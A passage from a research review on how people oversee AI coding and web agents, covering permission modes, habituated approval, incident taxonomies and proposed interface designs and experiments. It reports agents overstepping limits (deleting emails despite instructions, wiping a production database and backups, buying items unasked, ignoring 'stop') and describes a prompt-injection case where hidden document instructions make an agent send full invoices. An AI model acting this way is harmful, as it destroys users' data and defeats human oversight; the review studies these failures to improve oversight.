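An agent can also lose a limit while its mode stays the same. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) tested agents after a summary had replaced the earlier conversation. In one scenario, the user had told the agent not to delete any email and to wait for confirmation. The summary omitted these instructions, and the agent deleted three messages. To the user, this resembles an indirect mode change, because the agent now treats the same task differently although no label has changed. In another scenario, two models given the same incomplete summary behaved differently at the last step, so losing a limit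 does not always lead an agent to cross it.

The mode can also determine how much damage an agent's own error does. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI on a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. Most often, the model had tried to set up a temporary folder and deleted the user's home folder by mistake, while running with full access and no sandbox or automatic review. Users could have lost files this way even if they knew which mode was active.

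### A taxonomy of 695 incidents

Bug reports about three coding agents cover only a small part of how people use AI. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) draws on two public databases of AI incidents, which together held 3,754 records. Searches by product name, tag and title found 979 candidates, and removing 29 duplicates and 255 unsuitable cases left 695. The paper defines agents broadly, so the incidents involve chatbots and voice assistants as well as systems that edit files or run commands.

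Two of the researchers wrote short descriptions of what had gone wrong in 200 incidents and grouped similar ones. The team then revised the groups over more than sixteen rounds. The same two researchers coded 139 incidents independently and agreed well. They checked 280 records that their searches had missed and found 23 relevant incidents, all of which fit the existing categories. At that rate, the searches missed about 230 relevant incidents.

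Wang and colleagues classed an incident as low autonomy if a person was involved in each contribution the system made, and as high autonomy if the system took the lead. The percentages below are shares of each group, and one incident can count under several types:

| Failure type | Low autonomy (453 incidents) | High autonomy (242 incidents) | What changes as autonomy rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear agent role | 63 (14%) | 25 (10%) | People also misjudge the authority behind an agent's actions |
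| Unclear provenance | 184 (41%) | 40 (17%) | Information passes through more unseen steps |
| Limited visibility | 19 (4%) | 19 (8%) | Whole stretches of work are hidden, not just one action |
| Insufficient control | 45 (10%) | 36 (15%) | Users must set limits in advance or shut the agent down |
| Boundary violation | 170 (38%) | 91 (38%) | Overreach affects accounts, other systems and other people |
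| Failure goes undetected | 114 (25%) | 38 (16%) | Errors carry over into later actions |
| No timely intervention | 6 (1%) | 54 (22%) | The agent finishes before anyone can stop it |
| Intervention or handoff failure | 25 (6%) | 17 (7%) | The agent keeps acting while people try to stop it |
| No effective repair | 22 (5%) | 20 (8%) | Users must undo an action instead of correcting a statement |
| Accumulated behavioural drift | 43 (9%) | 13 (5%) | The agent's decisions move away from its goal |
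| Overextension of delegated authority | 16 (4%) | 28 (12%) | Old permissions lead to new actions |
| Unhealthy dependency | 49 (11%) | 5 (2%) | People also stop supervising or lose skills |

Incidents that left no time to intervene increase the most from low to high autonomy. In one high-autonomy incident, a coding agent deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds. Even a user who knew exactly which mode the agent was in would have had almost no time to react.

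The percentages describe published incidents, and Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from the differences between them. Most high-autonomy incidents are recent, so changes in products and in what journalists cover could explain some of the differences.

Wang and colleagues mention mode error as an earlier example of people losing track of automation, but it is not one of the 12 types. The nearest type is limited visibility, in which users cannot tell what an agent is doing, has done or will do next. But a person can know all of this and still lose control. A Meta employee watched an agent delete emails from her inbox and, from her phone, repeatedly told it to stop. It had deleted more than 200 emails by the time she reached her computer and ended the program.

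The databases do not record how much autonomy the agent had or whether it had to stop for approval. In one incident, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. The journalist may have thought the agent would only report prices, or may have known it could buy things but expected it to ask first. The taxonomy also puts users who approve a plan in the same high-autonomy group as those who see only a final summary, so it can't show what happens when an overseer moves between coarse monitoring and fine-grained intervention.

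### Errors that nobody reports

Ordinary mode errors may be missing from these records because people have little reason to report them. A developer who presses Shift+Tab once too often, notices the wrong label and presses it again has no problem to report. Someone who forgets that accept edits mode is on and loses an hour's work may see the loss as their own mistake, and so be unlikely to report it in a bug tracker, which is meant for faults in the software.

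An invented example shows how misleading the resulting public record could be. Suppose users experience 1,000 mode errors and 100 defects, and report one of the mode errors and 20 of the defects. Mode errors would make up 91% of the problems but only 5% of the reports.

Public complaints appear to be a poor guide to what users experience. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort 163,487 Reddit posts and found 6,623 descriptions of agents failing to work as their users expected, in 23 categories. They then asked 73 experienced users about these failures. The users recalled failures from only 14 categories on their own, but when they read example scenarios, at least one person recognised each of the 23. How often a failure appeared on Reddit had almost no relationship with how many users had experienced it (a correlation of 0.03). These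 estimates are rough because only 14 to 17 people judged each category.

The Reddit categories describe what the agent did wrong, so they could hide users' own errors. In 276 descriptions, an agent took a consequential action without asking. Some of these users may have forgotten that they had switched off permission prompts, while others may have had an agent that ignored its limits. In 52 descriptions, the agent stepped outside its role, for example by rewriting a document when the user wanted only advice. Nobody can separate the mode errors from the agents' failures without a record of which mode the agent was in and which mode the user believed it was in.

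### Experiments with overseers

Controlled studies could make that separation, but as of November 2026 no published experiment appears to have counted mode errors among people overseeing AI agents. The closest is the spreadsheet study by Kumar and colleagues, in which 24 people completed one task with a plan mode and another with an agent that made changes immediately. With the plan mode, people spent fewer turns refining the finished spreadsheet (1.4 on average, compared with 2.2) but took longer overall (10.4 minutes, compared with 8.8). Most people preferred the plan mode, and the spreadsheets were much the same.

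Kumar and colleagues did not report how often anyone typed a request while mistaken about the mode. Their design also gave participants few chances to forget the mode. Participants used each version in a separate task, right after a tutorial, and a prominent button showed whether plan mode was on. The agent began work only when participants clicked a button to execute the plan. Like the headset experiments, the study was not designed to test whether people remember a mode they chose long before.

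Other experiments measured failures of oversight that could occur even when the overseer knew exactly what the agent was allowed to do. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) examined whether 36 people found hidden defects in an agent's work. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people watching an agent use websites often overlooked manipulative designs and failed to intervene at the right moments. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes two more experiments, one with 48 people on when an agent should ask for confirmation and one with 113 on different ways of granting permission.

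## Approving without checking, a rival explanation

An overseer can know which permission mode an agent is in and still approve a disastrous command. If the prompt looks like the forty before it, she may press the approve button without reading the command. She has no false belief about the mode, so the earlier model, which traces every error to such a belief, predicts no error here. If oversight mostly fails this way, a clearer mode label will do little to help.

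Psychologists call this habituation, a weakening response to something that keeps recurring. In a related effect, vigilance decline, people watching for rare events miss more of them as time passes.

A permission prompt also rules out the simplest mode error, since someone looking at a request for approval could hardly think that the agent has stopped asking for it. She might still be wrong about something else, such as whether a sandbox would contain any damage, but she knows that the decision is hers.

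### One dangerous command among routine ones

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and Anthropic suspects that many users click by reflex. But most prompts probably concern safe commands, so careful users would approve nearly all of them too. To see whether people notice a dangerous command, the company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured.

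Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The classifier that reviews actions in auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

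Both checks together would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. Testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but 5% of those it allowed, so the commands that got past the classifier may also have been harder for people to recognise.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Habituation predicts this drop, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Suppose half the testers are careful and refuse 30% of the time, while the other half refuse 4% of the time. Together they refuse 17%. If the careless testers click faster and make up nearly everyone who reaches 50 prompts, the late refusal rate will be about 5% even though nobody has become less careful. Randomly assigning the position of the dangerous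 command would not fully solve this problem if some testers never reached 50 prompts.

The test environment may also have made the testers less careful, because they had no files of their own to lose. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% of the 107 people who answered questions about permissions were more willing to grant them in a controlled or isolated environment, and 30.8% were more careful at work than on personal projects. But knowing they were being evaluated may have made the testers more careful than usual. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how many developers would refuse the same command in their own code.

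The comparison with the classifier needs even more caution, because Anthropic makes the classifier and was explaining why it had made auto mode the default. The 89% means little without the share of safe commands the classifier also blocks, since a check that blocked every command would score 100%. Willison points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have gone through.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. A model classified 6.3% of those with manual approval as containing a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But the company recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to production systems, so the manual sessions may have involved riskier work.

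None of these objections makes the testers' approvals mode errors. The experimenters changed the text of a prompt but not the meaning of the approve button, which 910 people pressed.

### What rejection rates measure

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, but only 3% of requests for individual permissions. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more. It would be convenient if coarse review got more attention than fine-grained review, because an overseer could then approve a plan carefully and leave the individual actions alone. But the rejection rate depends on what people are reviewing as well as how closely they look:

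rejection rate = p × h + (1 − p) × f

Here p is the share of items that deserve rejection, h is the share of those that the reviewer rejects, and f is the share of acceptable items that the reviewer rejects anyway. These invented figures reproduce both of the real rejection rates:

| | Deserve rejection (p) | Bad items rejected (h) | Good items rejected (f) | Rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
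| Commands | 2% | 100% | 1% | 3% |
| Plans | 60% | 50% | 22.5% | 39% |

In this example, the person reviewing commands catches every bad one, while the person reviewing plans misses half. The real figures could come from this pattern or the opposite one, and the rejection rates alone are not enough to tell which. A developer may also reject a plan that contains no error, having thought of a better approach after reading it.

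People often refuse individual actions when many of them deserve refusal. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people with no software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to approve or refuse every action refused 59.6% of these seven and 5.9% of the actions that the task required. Overall, they refused about 27% of the prompts, nine times the 3% rate in Claude Code. The people and actions in the two settings are very different, but fine-grained review clearly doesn't always produce a rejection rate as low as 3%.

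Rejection rates for plans vary too. *Waypoint* (2026) reports that engineers approved 82% of the plans successfully generated by an earlier system, HULA, and warns that approval does not show how carefully they read the plans.

Developers' own accounts are better evidence that plans receive a lot of attention. The developers in *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) concentrated their effort on planning so that they would have less to supervise later. Some had one agent criticise another's plan until the two agreed. However, *Waypoint* cites interviews in which developers sometimes relied on the plan so that they could review less code, assuming that the agent had followed it. Reading a plan carefully offers little protection if the agent then departs from it and nobody checks.

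### Habit or earned trust

Attention to larger pieces of work may fade as well. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, examined 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests (proposed sets of code changes) from AI agents. The researchers divided each person's reviews into ten stages, from the earliest to the latest:

| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
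|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the changes | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on the code per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

In the same projects, approval of pull requests written by people fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, so the reviewers had not become more lenient about all code. The agents' pull requests did not get smaller either.

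But the agents may have improved, which would make it reasonable to approve more of their work. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality and accept that they cannot rule this out. They favour habituation because the reviewers who began approving more also commented less, whereas reviewers with well-founded trust should have kept inspecting as closely as before. This argument is weak because a reviewer with good reason to trust an agent also has good reason to spend less time checking it, and someone who approves a change usually has less to comment on than someone who wants it redone.

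Reading every prompt can be a poor use of time, as checking the mode in vi can be. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous and reading each takes ten seconds. Finding one dangerous command takes about 2.8 hours of reading. Approving everything unread saves time if the damage would take an hour to repair, but not if the command would delete a company's only copy of its database.

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 33.6% of respondents had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 20.6% approved them by default. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Yet 76.6% reported checking requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely than others. If developers do this, they should catch many of the commands that Anthropic's testers approved. Either people overestimate how selective they are, or the testers cared less about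 the consequences.

*Looks Fine to Me* studied 36 programmers who each used a coding agent on six tasks, two of which contained a defect that the automatic checks did not reveal. The agent always applied its edits directly, so participants had no change of mode to forget. They fixed only 28 of 71 hidden defects, and in 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

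When a hidden defect came immediately after a task with an obvious failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. A visible failure seems to make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. The second figure comes from six people, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty, although the gap in fix rates remained after adjusting for difficulty.

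However, participants fixed 28% of hidden defects in the first three tasks and 51% in the last three, so their attention did not simply decline with practice. The improvement came after they had seen how their earlier solutions performed. Users who approve a long series of safe commands get no such feedback, because nothing goes wrong to show them what they would have missed.

### When the prompt doesn't show the danger

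An overseer can also read every word of a prompt and still approve something harmful because the prompt leaves out what matters. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Instructions hidden in a document lead the agent to copy the full invoices into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and file name look right, so a careful reader of the prompt would have no reason to refuse.

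In their experiment, 80 people each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four interfaces:

| Information in the prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The same, with the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
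| The same facts, with a statement of the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

People with the shortest prompt took a median of 16 seconds, so they were hardly acting on reflex, but they still approved more than half of the unsafe requests. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the consequence may have helped further, but the estimate is compatible with no effect. Participants made only 12 decisions each and half the requests were unsafe, so they had little chance to form a habit.

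Bug reports contain both kinds of failure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. User approval played a part in 105. In 80 the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, approving "python3 setup.py" lets any code in that script run, but the prompt doesn't show that code.

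Missing information cannot explain all the results, though. Before Yan's simulated day began, participants judged example actions. One group then wrote standing rules for four kinds of action, and most of their rules told the agent to ask. When the agent later asked about 56 actions that they had said it should never take, they approved 24, even though the prompts described these actions in plain language, including the recipient or amount.

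The number of prompts cannot explain this either. People in the rule-writing group saw an average of 11 prompts instead of 18, but approved 67% of the unrequested actions that reached them, compared with 40% among people who saw every prompt. Their rules had already filtered out some actions, so the groups are not strictly comparable, and 18 prompts may be too few to cause habituation. Still, showing people fewer prompts may not improve their decisions.

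### Routine and deliberate thinking

Watching an agent can narrow people's attention even when they don't have to answer a stream of prompts. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, 22 people completed eight web tasks themselves and watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator completing eight others. Each site contained a manipulative design, such as a pre-ticked box for sharing personal data. Participants could pause or skip the recording to object, and letting it play counted as approval.

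Supervised agents avoided the manipulation more often than people working alone on 10 of the 16 designs, equally often on four and less often on two. With the pre-ticked box, for example, avoidance rose from 33% to 80%. But supervising participants noticed fewer of the manipulative designs. They often avoided one only because they stopped the agent when it did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions. Several looked only at the product the agent had selected, and one said, "I did not even see other ones".

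Other experiments found overseers missing problems in front of them. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people overlooked small but important errors in a detailed list of an agent's steps. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that only 8.6% of 303 participants noticed when an agent compromised by an attacker was deceiving them.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) explain such failures with a theory that divides thinking into fast, automatic thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. Routine decisions encourage fast thinking, while good oversight needs slow thinking, and they argue that people do not easily switch between them in the middle of a task. People will therefore tend to respond automatically to a dangerous command that arrives among routine ones, even if they would have recognised the danger had they been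 asked to look for it.

This resembles the cost of switching tasks, but the delays in the laboratory lasted fractions of a second, while careless approval can continue for a whole session. The approve button also does the same thing whichever way the overseer is thinking, so the two kinds of thinking are not modes in the sense used for vi.

Mitchell and colleagues reviewed existing research and did not test the claim themselves. The browser study gives some reason to doubt the strongest form of the claim. Participants almost always examined an action when Operator asked them to confirm it, as it did before placing an order, so they could evidently switch from casual watching to closer inspection. But these requests were rare and came at obviously important moments, whereas a coding agent may ask dozens of times about actions that nearly always turn out to be harmless.

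### How to tell the explanations apart

Some failures can have only one of these causes. A developer who waits for a prompt that never comes, because the agent no longer asks, has not approved anything by habit. Where a prompt does appear and someone wrongly approves it, the explanations predict different patterns:

| Change in the situation | Mode errors | Habitual approval | Missing information |
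|---|---|---|---|
| The person has answered many prompts in the same mode | little change | more errors | little change |
| The mode has just changed | more errors | little change | little change |
| The person has just returned from an interruption | more errors | little change, or fewer errors after a rest | little change |
| The display makes the current mode more obvious | fewer errors | little change | little change |
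| The prompt explains the consequences | little change | little change if the person doesn't read it | fewer errors |

Mode errors should cluster after switches and interruptions, when habits from the previous mode carry over and people lose track of which mode they are in. Habitual approval should become more common as people see more prompts, whatever the mode.

The number of prompts and the time since the last mode change often rise together, so the two patterns are hard to separate in ordinary records. In a session that stays in Manual mode from the start, each new prompt also comes longer after the last reminder of the mode. Altmann and Gray found that people gradually got worse at a task as more time passed since the instruction, so some mode errors may also become more common with time. A fair comparison requires people who have answered the same number of prompts but changed modes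 at different points.

Researchers could also misread the effect of a more obvious mode label. If errors fall when the screen turns pink, people may be remembering the mode better, or the unfamiliar colour may have made them more attentive. Testing an equally striking change that gives no information about the mode would help separate the two effects.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's work and tracking whether people spend less time on reviews while approving just as much. Both methods could reveal careless approval, but neither shows which mode the person thought the agent was in. Someone who approves a planted deletion may not have read it, or may have read it and thought the agent was working in a sandbox.

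Habit can also cause mode errors. A developer who answers a Claude Code prompt without reading the options may pick the one that also switches the session to auto mode, then keep waiting for prompts that no longer appear.

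## Interface designs that follow and an experiment to test them

If auto mode ended automatically after 20 minutes, a developer who switched to it by reflex could be wrong about the mode for at most that long. Makers of industrial robots use a much stricter version, in which the robot may move only while a person keeps hold of a switch.

### The enabling switch on industrial robots

A worker who programs a robot often stands within reach of its arm. She carries a portable control called a teach pendant, which has an enabling switch with three positions:

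| Grip | Effect |
|---|---|
| Released | the robot stops |
| Light squeeze | the robot can move |
| Hard squeeze | the robot stops |

Older "dead-man" switches had two positions and stopped the machine only when the person let go. Fryman (2002), in *New Thinking in Machinery Safeguarding Strategy*, explains that many people grip harder when something goes wrong, so the newer switch stops the robot whether the person lets go or squeezes hard. IDEC's *What is a 3-position enabling switch?* adds that the switch stays off while the hand opens after a hard squeeze. Otherwise, the robot could restart as the switch passed back through its middle position.

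The light squeeze permits movement but does not start it, according to an international standard's definition quoted in an ABB robot manual. Picking up the pendant clumsily therefore doesn't set the arm in motion. *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, guidance from the US workplace safety agency OSHA, also limits the robot to 250 millimetres per second. At that speed, the arm travels 12.5 centimetres in half a second, which gives the worker some time to react.

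Factories use the switch only for this close work. Universal Robots' *3PE Teach Pendant Button Functions* says nobody has to hold the switch when the company's robots are in automatic mode. Fences, interlocked gates and sensors protect people instead. Fryman reports that users were generally satisfied with the three-position design but gives no injury figures, so the case for it rests mainly on how frightened people behave.

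An overseer could hold down a key while an AI agent carries out the few actions she is checking, and releasing the key would pause the agent. A keyboard can't detect a hard squeeze, but pressing any unexpected key could also pause the agent. When she leaves the agent to work alone, a sandbox and deny rules would serve as the fence.

### Why holding fails over hours

Train drivers have had to hold a safety control for whole journeys. On 31 January 2003, a passenger train near Waterfall, south of Sydney, accelerated at full power and overturned on a curve at about 117 kilometres per hour, killing the driver and six passengers. According to the NSW Ministry of Transport's *Waterfall*, the driver had very probably become incapacitated. The safety pedal should have applied the brakes but did not.

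The driver weighed about 118 kilograms. In tests, the legs of people weighing more than 110 kilograms could hold the pedal in place by weight alone. The pedals investigators measured took 84 to 96 newtons to set, but stayed set under roughly half that force.

Some drivers also defeated the pedal deliberately by wedging a flag stick above it. Investigators found matching wear marks in all 29 cars they sampled, although maintenance staff may have made some of the marks. Drivers had complained of injuries similar to repetitive strain injury. A control that is tiring to hold gives people a reason to defeat it, and once defeated it offers no protection in an emergency.

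German railways tried to prevent this by making drivers release the pedal regularly. *The SIFA Train Function Safety Circuit* (Peter, Fuchs and colleagues, 1983) describes a device that shows a light after 30 seconds without a release, sounds a horn after 32.5 and stops the train after 35. A wedge or a heavy leg holding the pedal down therefore can't keep the train moving. But drivers said that after a few months, releasing the pedal became "second nature". Sample recordings of brain activity, made in a dark, silent room, showed people in light sleep rousing briefly, releasing the pedal on time and becoming drowsy again. The paper does not report how often this happened.

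Regular renewal can still detect a person who has collapsed. An analysis for the Waterfall inquiry concluded that a similar device would have prevented the crash. But renewal is much weaker evidence that someone is paying attention, which an overseer of an AI agent needs to do.

### Permission that runs out

Permission for an AI agent to work alone could expire after a set time, so the overseer wouldn't have to hold a control. A 35-second limit would require about 823 renewals in an eight-hour day, and a 20-minute limit would require 24. But the longer limit would leave the agent unsupervised for longer. With the 20-minute limit, if the overseer stopped paying attention at a random moment, the agent would keep its permission for another ten minutes on average.

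Software can do a lot in ten minutes. The coding agent that deleted a company's production database took about nine seconds, so no practical time limit would have prevented the deletion. Limiting the number or kind of actions would control the possible damage more directly.

If overseers renew permission by clicking "Continue" 24 times a day, the click could become as automatic as releasing the train pedal. Asking them to choose what the agent may do next would require more thought, but it would also take longer, and an agent working overnight would stop until someone returned.

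When permission expires, the mode changes indirectly, and this can cause the opposite error, where the overseer thinks the agent is working while it waits for her. That error wastes time but doesn't delete files, so it is usually the better one to risk.

### A stop command that works in every mode

If a stop command has the same effect in every mode, people can use it safely without knowing the current mode. In the earlier model of mode errors, d is then zero for that command. Under the standard that ABB quotes, a robot's emergency stop has this property because it overrides every other control.

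Typing "STOP" to an AI agent, as the Gemini CLI user did, is less reliable than a stop control outside the model, because the model has to interpret the word. Such a control would block any new action until the user allowed one.

Stopping everything can be disruptive, however. Fryman warns that workers whose only stop control is a drastic emergency stop will try to defeat it if it gets in the way of their job. The 1999 US robot standard therefore also required a safety stop, which can halt part of a production line and is easier to restart from. An AI agent could similarly have a pause that preserves its work and an emergency stop that ends every running command. Each control would need to do the same thing in every mode, or the two would create a new source of mode errors.

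Users also need to know what a stop has done. This is one of three design requirements that Yan draws from the 30 episodes of lost control. In one Codex episode, part of the software reported an error after another part had completed the change, so the user tried again and created duplicate work. In another, a user stopped a stalled step, but the next message restarted it.

Yan recommends that the interface confirm a stop with a lasting change of state, distinguish completed actions from cancelled ones, and mark retries so that they can't repeat a change. For scheduled tasks, the interface should show the number of runs and the next stopping point. The user whose schedule had a limit of 17 runs could then have noticed the problem at the 18th run instead of counting 116 afterwards.

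Yan also requires the interface to show which version of the work a recovery will restore. After an unexpected shutdown, one Codex user resumed a session and finished the work. Two restarts later, the newer conversation had vanished and an old checkpoint had reappeared with a Continue button. The user did not press it, fearing that it would repeat actions that had already taken effect. Yan recommends showing what Continue will repeat, and separating recovery of the conversation from recovery of files or outside systems. Yan has not tested these proposals.

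### Showing what the mode does

A permission prompt could show the active mode, so that overseers see it while deciding. The pink screen in the pedal experiment suggests that conspicuous reminders can help. But a prompt appears only when the agent asks for approval, and the most dangerous mode error is expecting a prompt when the agent no longer asks. The mode therefore also needs to appear beside the box where the overseer types instructions.

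Describing a mode's effect would help more than naming the mode. The label "Deletes project files without asking" would inform both an overseer who has forgotten that accept edits mode is on and one who never knew that it covers deletions. This is close to Yan's remaining requirement, to show where a permission applies. When a user delegates work, Yan wants the interface to show which part of the software enforces each limit, which actions the limit covers, how long it lasts and what can bypass it.

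All this information takes time to read, as the slower decisions in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues showed. People may also stop reading a description that appears dozens of times a day. One compromise is to show the full description when the mode changes and a short version at other times.

A label must also be accurate to be useful. In the Codex case, a hidden task policy overrode the user's full access setting, so a larger label showing that setting would still have misled the user. Yan suggests displaying a record that a check ran when the agent acted, and using a safe default when the software can't tell which rule applies.

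### Announcing changes of mode

A notice can reach people who are not looking at the label. Aaron Sklar and Nadine Sarter tested this with 21 flight instructors in a simulator, where an automated system changed mode without a command. A third of the instructors received a visual signal, a third a vibration on the wrist, and a third both. According to Ohio State University's *Vibrations May Deliver Crucial Information To Pilots* (2000), those with only the visual signal noticed 83% of the changes, while the other two groups noticed nearly all. For one kind of change, the vibration cut the response time from about five seconds to two.

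The instructors had been told to detect these changes, so the experiment doesn't show how many they would notice on an ordinary flight. Each group had only seven people. But Sarter reports in *Multimodal Communication In Support of Coordinative Functions in Human-Machine Teams* that the vibrations did not make pilots worse at their other tasks. Vibrations on the inner and outer wrist stood for different changes, and pilots confused them in only seven of 168 cases. They sometimes missed a vibration while using that arm to move the controls.

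For an AI agent, the equivalent might be a sound or a buzz from the overseer's phone, but such notices interrupt other work. Sarter describes an experiment in which people dealt promptly with interruptions they could not postpone, but made more errors in the task they had left. When they could postpone the interruptions, they were more accurate on continuous tasks but risked responding too late.

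It would make sense to interrupt the overseer immediately when a change gives the agent more freedom, such as when auto mode resumes after a pause. A change that makes the agent ask more often could produce a quieter notice. Either notice should stay on the screen until the overseer sees it, since she may be away from her desk when the mode changes.

### Fewer modes

Removing a mode prevents every error that involves it, but a designer can easily remove a label and leave the mode in place. Claude Code's plan mode blocks edits in some sessions but not in others, so it is two modes by the table definition, although the status bar shows the same words for both. Giving them different names would not add a mode.

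Removing modes can also remove useful combinations, and Sellen and colleagues doubted that designers could ever eliminate modes altogether. Reducing the differences between modes may be more practical. If every mode required confirmation before the agent permanently deleted files, a person who mistook the mode could still lose time, but not those files. The drawback would be more prompts and some unattended jobs that stop halfway.

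### What interface changes did for eight tutors

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, October 2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they oversaw an AI learning assistant in their ordinary work. The tutors read students' conversations with the assistant afterwards and gave feedback on its behaviour. They had no agent modes to confuse, but their work was repetitive, which can make people stop paying attention.

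The tutors found the task tedious and could not tell whether their feedback changed anything. In week nine, the researchers introduced six changes:

| Change | What happened |
|---|---|
| A filter for choosing conversations | tutors valued the control, and some found the work more stimulating |
| A page for sharing conversations with other tutors | it created a sense of community |
| Comments on the tutors' own feedback | tutors found them useful but wanted them more often |
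| A way to save conversations for later | one tutor used it to collect cases to discuss with colleagues |
| Messages to students | some tutors used them for more direct intervention |
| One revision of the assistant's instructions, based on tutors' feedback | tutors valued it but wanted continuing improvements |

Tutors still doubted that their interventions mattered. The researchers had used the feedback to change the assistant only once. This supports Yan's point about making the result of an intervention visible, but a better screen can do that only when the intervention has a result.

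Tutors also disagreed about how the assistant should behave. One noticed that they had judged the same thing a problem in one conversation but not in another. Faas and colleagues argue that an interface can reveal such disagreements but cannot settle them. Someone responsible for the system has to decide what it should do. Similarly, if nobody has decided whether an agent may send customer data to a supplier, a permission prompt can reveal the gap but cannot fill it.

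The study had no comparison group, and tutors used the new interface for only about three weeks. It measured how they experienced the work, not whether they found more of the assistant's errors, and the results were mixed. Tutors praised the sharing page, but seven of the eight rated the task's connection to other people the same as before or lower.

### A proposed experiment

The proposed experiment would measure how often overseers make mode errors and whether a held control or a stronger indicator reduces them.

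Participants who already use coding agents would each supervise an agent working on a copy of a software project and switch between two modes. During monitoring, the agent acts without asking and the participant reads summaries. During single-action control, the agent proposes each action and waits for the participant to respond. If a participant typed "Delete the old test files", the agent would therefore delete the files during monitoring but only propose deleting them during single-action control. Written instructions would tell participants when to switch and which actions they must check first, but would not remind them which mode was active.

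The experiment would vary two features:

| Feature | One version | The other version |
|---|---|---|
| Authority over single actions | held: lasts while a pedal stays down | latched: one press starts it and another ends it |
| Mode indicator | weak: a few words in the status bar | strong: the whole window changes colour |

In both pedal versions, ending single-action control would pause the agent, and the user would have to press a separate key to let it work alone again. If the user's foot slipped off the pedal, the agent would stop instead of working on its own. Holding the pedal can keep users from forgetting the mode, but the hold can also fail unnoticed, so the experiment would need to record both effects.

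After half of the switches, chosen at random, a task on a second screen would interrupt the participant for ten seconds to two minutes. The second screen would be on the same desk, so the participant could keep a foot on the pedal. Errors caused by forgetting should be more common after these interruptions, particularly with the latched pedal and the weak indicator.

The main measure would be whether a participant made at least one mode error between one switch and the next. Counting each such period once prevents a single lapse from looking like several errors, as "llll" would in vi. Two kinds of behaviour would count:

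- giving an instruction that requires a proposal first while the agent is free to act without one
- waiting for a proposal while the agent works alone, or for progress while the agent waits for approval

The computer's log does not record why someone did these things. So after one switch in five, the screen would freeze just before an instruction took effect, and the participant would predict whether the agent would act or ask. A wrong prediction would be evidence of a false belief about the mode, while a correct one would suggest carelessness or a misread task. These questions would have to be rare, because they might remind people to check the mode. To separate mode errors from habitual approval, the experiment would have participants answer equal numbers of prompts but change modes at different points.

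The experiment could also measure how long people take to resume work after an interruption, as Sellen and colleagues did. The first action after the interruption should be a keystroke in every condition, so that moving a foot is never compared with moving a hand. The experimenters should report mistimed pedal presses separately and also include them in a total.

### How many people the experiment needs

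Suppose that errors follow 5% of switches with the latched pedal and 2.5% with the held one. Nobody has measured these rates for AI agents. The 5% rate is close to the 5.8% error rate of students in the UNRAVEL experiment just after the longer interruption, although those were not mode errors.

The number of independent switches needed in each condition is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

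Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The figure 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. With rates of 0.05 and 0.025, n is 7.84 × 0.071875 / 0.000625, or about 902.

Switches by the same person are not independent, since some people are more careful than others. If each person makes m switches and the correlation between them is ρ, the required number grows by a factor of:

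1 + (m − 1) × ρ

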